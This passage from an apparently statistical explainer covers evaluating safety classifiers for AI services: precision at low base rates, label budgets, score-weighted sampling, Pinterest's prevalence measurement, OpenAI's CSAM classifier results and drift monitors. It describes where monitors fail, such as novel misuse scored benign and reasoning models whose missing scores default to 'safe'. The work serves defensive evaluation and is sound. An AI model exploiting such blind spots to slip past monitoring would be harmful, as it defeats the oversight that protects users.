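| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 31% |

The classifier would miss more than half of all unsafe exchanges at the strictest of these settings, and a reader could not tell this from its AUROC of 0.995.

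The weak point of this measure is the threshold. If a threshold flags one of 1,000 benign items, its true false-positive rate could be from 0.003% to 0.56%. If it flags 100 of 100,000, the range is 0.08% to 0.12%. A published recall "at a false-positive rate of 0.1%" therefore means little if the test had only 1,000 benign items. The builder should also check the chosen threshold on benign items not used to choose it.

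### How many labels a test needs

In the running example, half of all flags would be right if the false-positive rate were 0.009%. To show that a classifier is below this limit, an operator can use the rule of three. If a test on *n* benign items produces no false flag, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.009% gives about 33,000 items. The test has to be larger if it allows some false flags:

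| False flags allowed | Benign items needed to show a rate below 0.009% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 70,000 |
| 3 | 86,000 |

The operator has to choose the row before starting. Adding items after each failure until the classifier passes would make the 95% meaningless.

A good classifier can easily fail the smallest test, which requires no false flags in 33,000 items. If its true false-flag rate is half the limit, it will raise 1.5 false flags on average and have only a 22% chance of passing. Even at a tenth of the limit, its chance of passing is 74%.

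The operator can run the classifier on a random sample of traffic and have people label only the exchanges it flags, since nearly every exchange in the sample is benign. A sample of 33,000 would contain about three unsafe exchanges, and a classifier that met the limit would flag perhaps half a dozen exchanges in total.

Measuring recall takes many more labels because the operator has to find unsafe items that the classifier may have missed. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 100 unsafe exchanges by random sampling takes about a million labels. If the classifier catches 90 of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 83% to 94%. Distinguishing a classifier with 90% recall from one with 85% takes about 680 unsafe items for each if they are tested on separate samples, and fewer if they are tested on the same items. If the unsafe exchanges were split equally among 20 kinds of harm,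 measuring recall on 100 of each kind would take about 20 million labels.

### Sampling by score

An operator can save labels by sampling suspicious exchanges more often than others. Each exchange *i* gets a known probability *p*ᵢ of entering the sample, which may depend on its score. The estimate then counts each labelled exchange 1/*p*ᵢ times:

estimated number of unsafe items = sum of 1/*p*ᵢ over the unsafe items in the sample

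An unsafe exchange adds 1/*p*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as no exchange has a probability of zero. But it can be far off in any one sample.

Suppose the operator in the running example has read all the flagged exchanges and found the 900 unsafe ones. To estimate recall, it also labels 10,000 exchanges chosen at random from the 9,899,110 that the classifier passed. Each sampled exchange represents about 990 passed exchanges. The unflagged traffic contains 100 misses, so the sample will contain an average of 0.1 misses.

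| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 990 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1,980 | 31% |

The true recall is 90%, but the procedure can never give an estimate near that. The estimated number of misses averages 100 over many repetitions, but the operator has only one sample. In nine cases out of ten, the operator would conclude that the classifier misses nothing, and in most of the others it would suspect a serious failure.

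Labeling more exchanges and sampling them with unequal probabilities both improve the measurement. In the next table, the operator labels 100,000 unflagged exchanges, concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold. The second column is hypothetical because nobody would know where the misses are.

| Unflagged exchanges | True misses | Labels | Each label stands for | Misses found, on average |
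|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 100,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 5 | 12 |
| Next 900,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Remaining 8.9 million | 10 | 50,000 | 178 | 0.06 |

The estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 54, compared with 99 when 100,000 labels are spread evenly. An estimate within one standard deviation of the truth would put recall between 85% and 95%.

The lowest band is still a problem because its sample will usually contain no unsafe exchanges, and the standard formula then gives zero uncertainty for that band. By the rule of three, finding none in 50,000 is compatible with up to 534 misses among the 8.9 million. If the other two bands gave an estimate of 90, recall could be as low as 59%. A new kind of misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise would fall in this band.

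### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses score-assisted sampling to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each image therefore counts in proportion to its views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run daily for over a year.

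Each item's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the system samples by views alone. Raising γ favours items with high scores, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they stay in the sample. If *p* is an item's chance of selection on each draw, and its label is 1 for violating and 0 otherwise, then:

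estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label / *p*) / sum of (views / *p*)

The score affects which items the system examines but never serves as a label. If the classifiers get worse, the estimate stays right on average and its confidence interval widens. When the company replaces a scoring model, the team draws samples with the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

Very unequal weights waste labels, and the team tracks this with the effective sample size:

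effective sample size = (sum of *a*)² / (sum of *a*²), where *a* = views / *p*

If 9,900 labelled items have an *a* of 1 and 100 have an *a* of 1,000, the 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 121.

A language model that handles images and text labels the sample, using the policy and a prompt that experts have reviewed. The model must reach a minimum quality on expert-labelled items before launch, and people then recheck a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's F1 was within about 0.5% of that of human reviewers, at less than a tenth of the cost.

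The company keeps the prevalence figures confidential but gives these results for three policy areas. The second column compares the share of violating items in the sample with the share under sampling by views alone. The last column gives the smallest change between two weeks that the system would detect 80% of the time.

| Policy area | Increase in violating share of sample | Labels a day | Detectable change, relative to the average |
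|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These policies are probably violated in more than one of every 10,000 views. By the paper's formulas, detecting a change of 6.5% requires at least 525 violating items in each day's sample. At a rate of one in 10,000, 100,000 labels would yield about 114 violating items, even with the 11.4-fold increase. For very rare violations, Dobi and colleagues suggest more labels or weekly totals. They also warn that a few items with large weights can dominate a day's estimate, so they keep the sampled items for people to check when the estimate jumps.

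### Correcting for the labeller's errors

A labeller that makes mistakes biases the estimate, however carefully the operator draws the sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, removes the bias if the labeller's own recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* are known:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the earlier equation for the chance of an "unsafe" label, solved for the true rate. At low base rates, the correction subtracts two almost equal numbers. The table shows the corrected rate for a labeller with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate when the operator's estimate of *f* is slightly wrong.

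| True rate | Measured rate | Corrected with *f* = 0.4% | Corrected with *f* = 0.5% | Corrected with *f* = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.95% | 10.1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1.45% | 1.10% | 1% | 0.90% |
| 0.01% | 0.509% | 0.116% | 0.01% | −0.096% |

In the last row, an error of a tenth of a percentage point can make the answer nearly twelve times the truth or make it negative. Checking the labeller on 10,000 benign items would leave a standard error of 0.07 percentage points in *f*, which is about seven times the true rate. To reduce the standard error of the corrected rate to 20%, the operator would have to check about 14 million benign items. Having people label a million exchanges directly would be cheaper. Dobi and colleagues offer the correction as an option, but in production they prefer to monitor the labeller's error rates and leave the main figure uncorrected.

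Label errors distort an estimate of recall even more. In the three-band sample above, this labeller would wrongly mark about 500 of the 100,000 exchanges unsafe. After weighting, those errors would count as about 49,500 misses that don't exist, and the estimated recall would be 2% instead of 90%. Having people reread every exchange that the labeller marks unsafe would remove most of these errors and would take only about 513 careful readings. It would not recover the 5% of misses that the labeller passed as benign, but they hardly affect the result.

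### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, free to organisations it approves. The classifier looks for images that nobody has identified before, which can't be found by matching against a database of known images. In its model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested, OpenAI (2026) reports separate offline and online evaluations, the first on a fixed test set and the second on live images.

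A fixed test set can show which images the classifier misses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the test data came from past cases through the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If each group had 100 images, the smallest gap would be nearly four standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the gap applies to real images only if the test set resembles them.

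Precision needs to be measured on live traffic. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST makes free safety tools and was a launch partner for the classifier, so it is not a neutral judge of the product, but the warning follows from how precision is calculated. Precision falls as abusive images become rarer, and they are presumably far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set built from past cases.

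OpenAI's main live result compares its new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

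The comparison gives more information about false alarms than about recall. If 10% of the old tool's flags were right, false alarms fell by 53%, and if 40% were right, they fell by 80%. But the comparison omits abusive images that neither tool flagged, so "about the same number" means that the two tools have similar recall on these uploads, whether high or low.

Early users of the classifier reported other figures. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts models for generating images and video, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* gives 72% as the share of all alerts on live images. The difference matters because precision is normally higher among the highest scores. Newsroom America's account is more specific and probably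 the right one. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This ban rate doesn't measure precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban the user behind a correct flag.

Even a reliable estimate of 72% precision would not carry over to another platform. At that precision, the odds that a flagged image is abusive are about 2.6 to 1. If abusive images were ten times rarer elsewhere and the threshold stayed the same, the odds would be 0.26 to 1 and the precision about 20%.

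A much larger scan had a far lower precision. In 2025, Amazon reported 1,098,047 suspected images and videos from the public web, found while screening training data for its AI models. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%, and withdrew the other reports. Amazon's method, threshold and material differed from fal's, so the two figures don't show which detector is better.

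### Detecting shifts after deployment

A test measures a classifier on traffic the operator collected on a particular day. Users and topics change, and the labels that would reveal a drop in accuracy usually arrive late or never. Some monitors therefore track the classifier's scores, which need no labels.

In a study from June 2026, Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

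*D* = the largest gap, over all scores *s*, between the share of recent scores at or below *s* and the share of reference scores at or below *s*

Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams without any shift and recording the largest *D* in each. The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of runs, counting only those where it also raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 items after the shift.

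Leong points out that these results don't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference text was benign and most of the shifted text was harmful, so the unsafe share rose from almost nothing to a majority. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm, because its scores should rise when more of the text is unsafe.

Real changes in misuse are much smaller. If the unsafe share in the running example rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the score distribution would move by at most 0.0009. With two windows of 100 scores, chance often produces gaps of up to 0.19. Each window would need about 4.5 million scores for a gap of 0.0009 to stand out. The hypothetical service handles that many in half a day, but a monitor this sensitive would also react to the change in traffic on every weekend and school holiday. In Leong's tests, varied production traffic raised the false alarm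 rate 5.4-fold until the monitor was recalibrated on that traffic.

A tenfold rise in unsafe exchanges would increase the number of flags by only 8%, and an exam season might cause the same increase. A small labelled sample of flags would reveal the rise more clearly, because the number of unsafe exchanges per 1,000 flagged would go from about 9 to about 83.

After an alarm, an operator might want to reuse old labelled data by giving more weight to the items that resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this with a logistic regression trained to tell old text from new using the classifiers' internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, it separated the two perfectly, so every old item got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect, with no warning that it had failed. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of shift. The operator's uncertainty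 sets should contain the right label a chosen share of the time, and the actual share rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

Language models that reason before answering can use up their token limit before they give a score, and the software may then record a default value. With a 16-token limit, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. If the default means "safe", a model that returns no valid scores has a false-positive rate of zero, which looks perfect, but its recall is also zero. Counting missing scores as errors exposes the problem.

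A new kind of misuse that the classifier scores as benign is harder to notice. If 500 such exchanges a day joined the 1,000 in the running example and the classifier missed them all, recall would fall from 90% to 60%, but the number of flags, their precision and the distribution of scores would hardly change. The operator would have to label unflagged traffic to find the new exchanges, which would make up about one in 20,000 of the unflagged exchanges.
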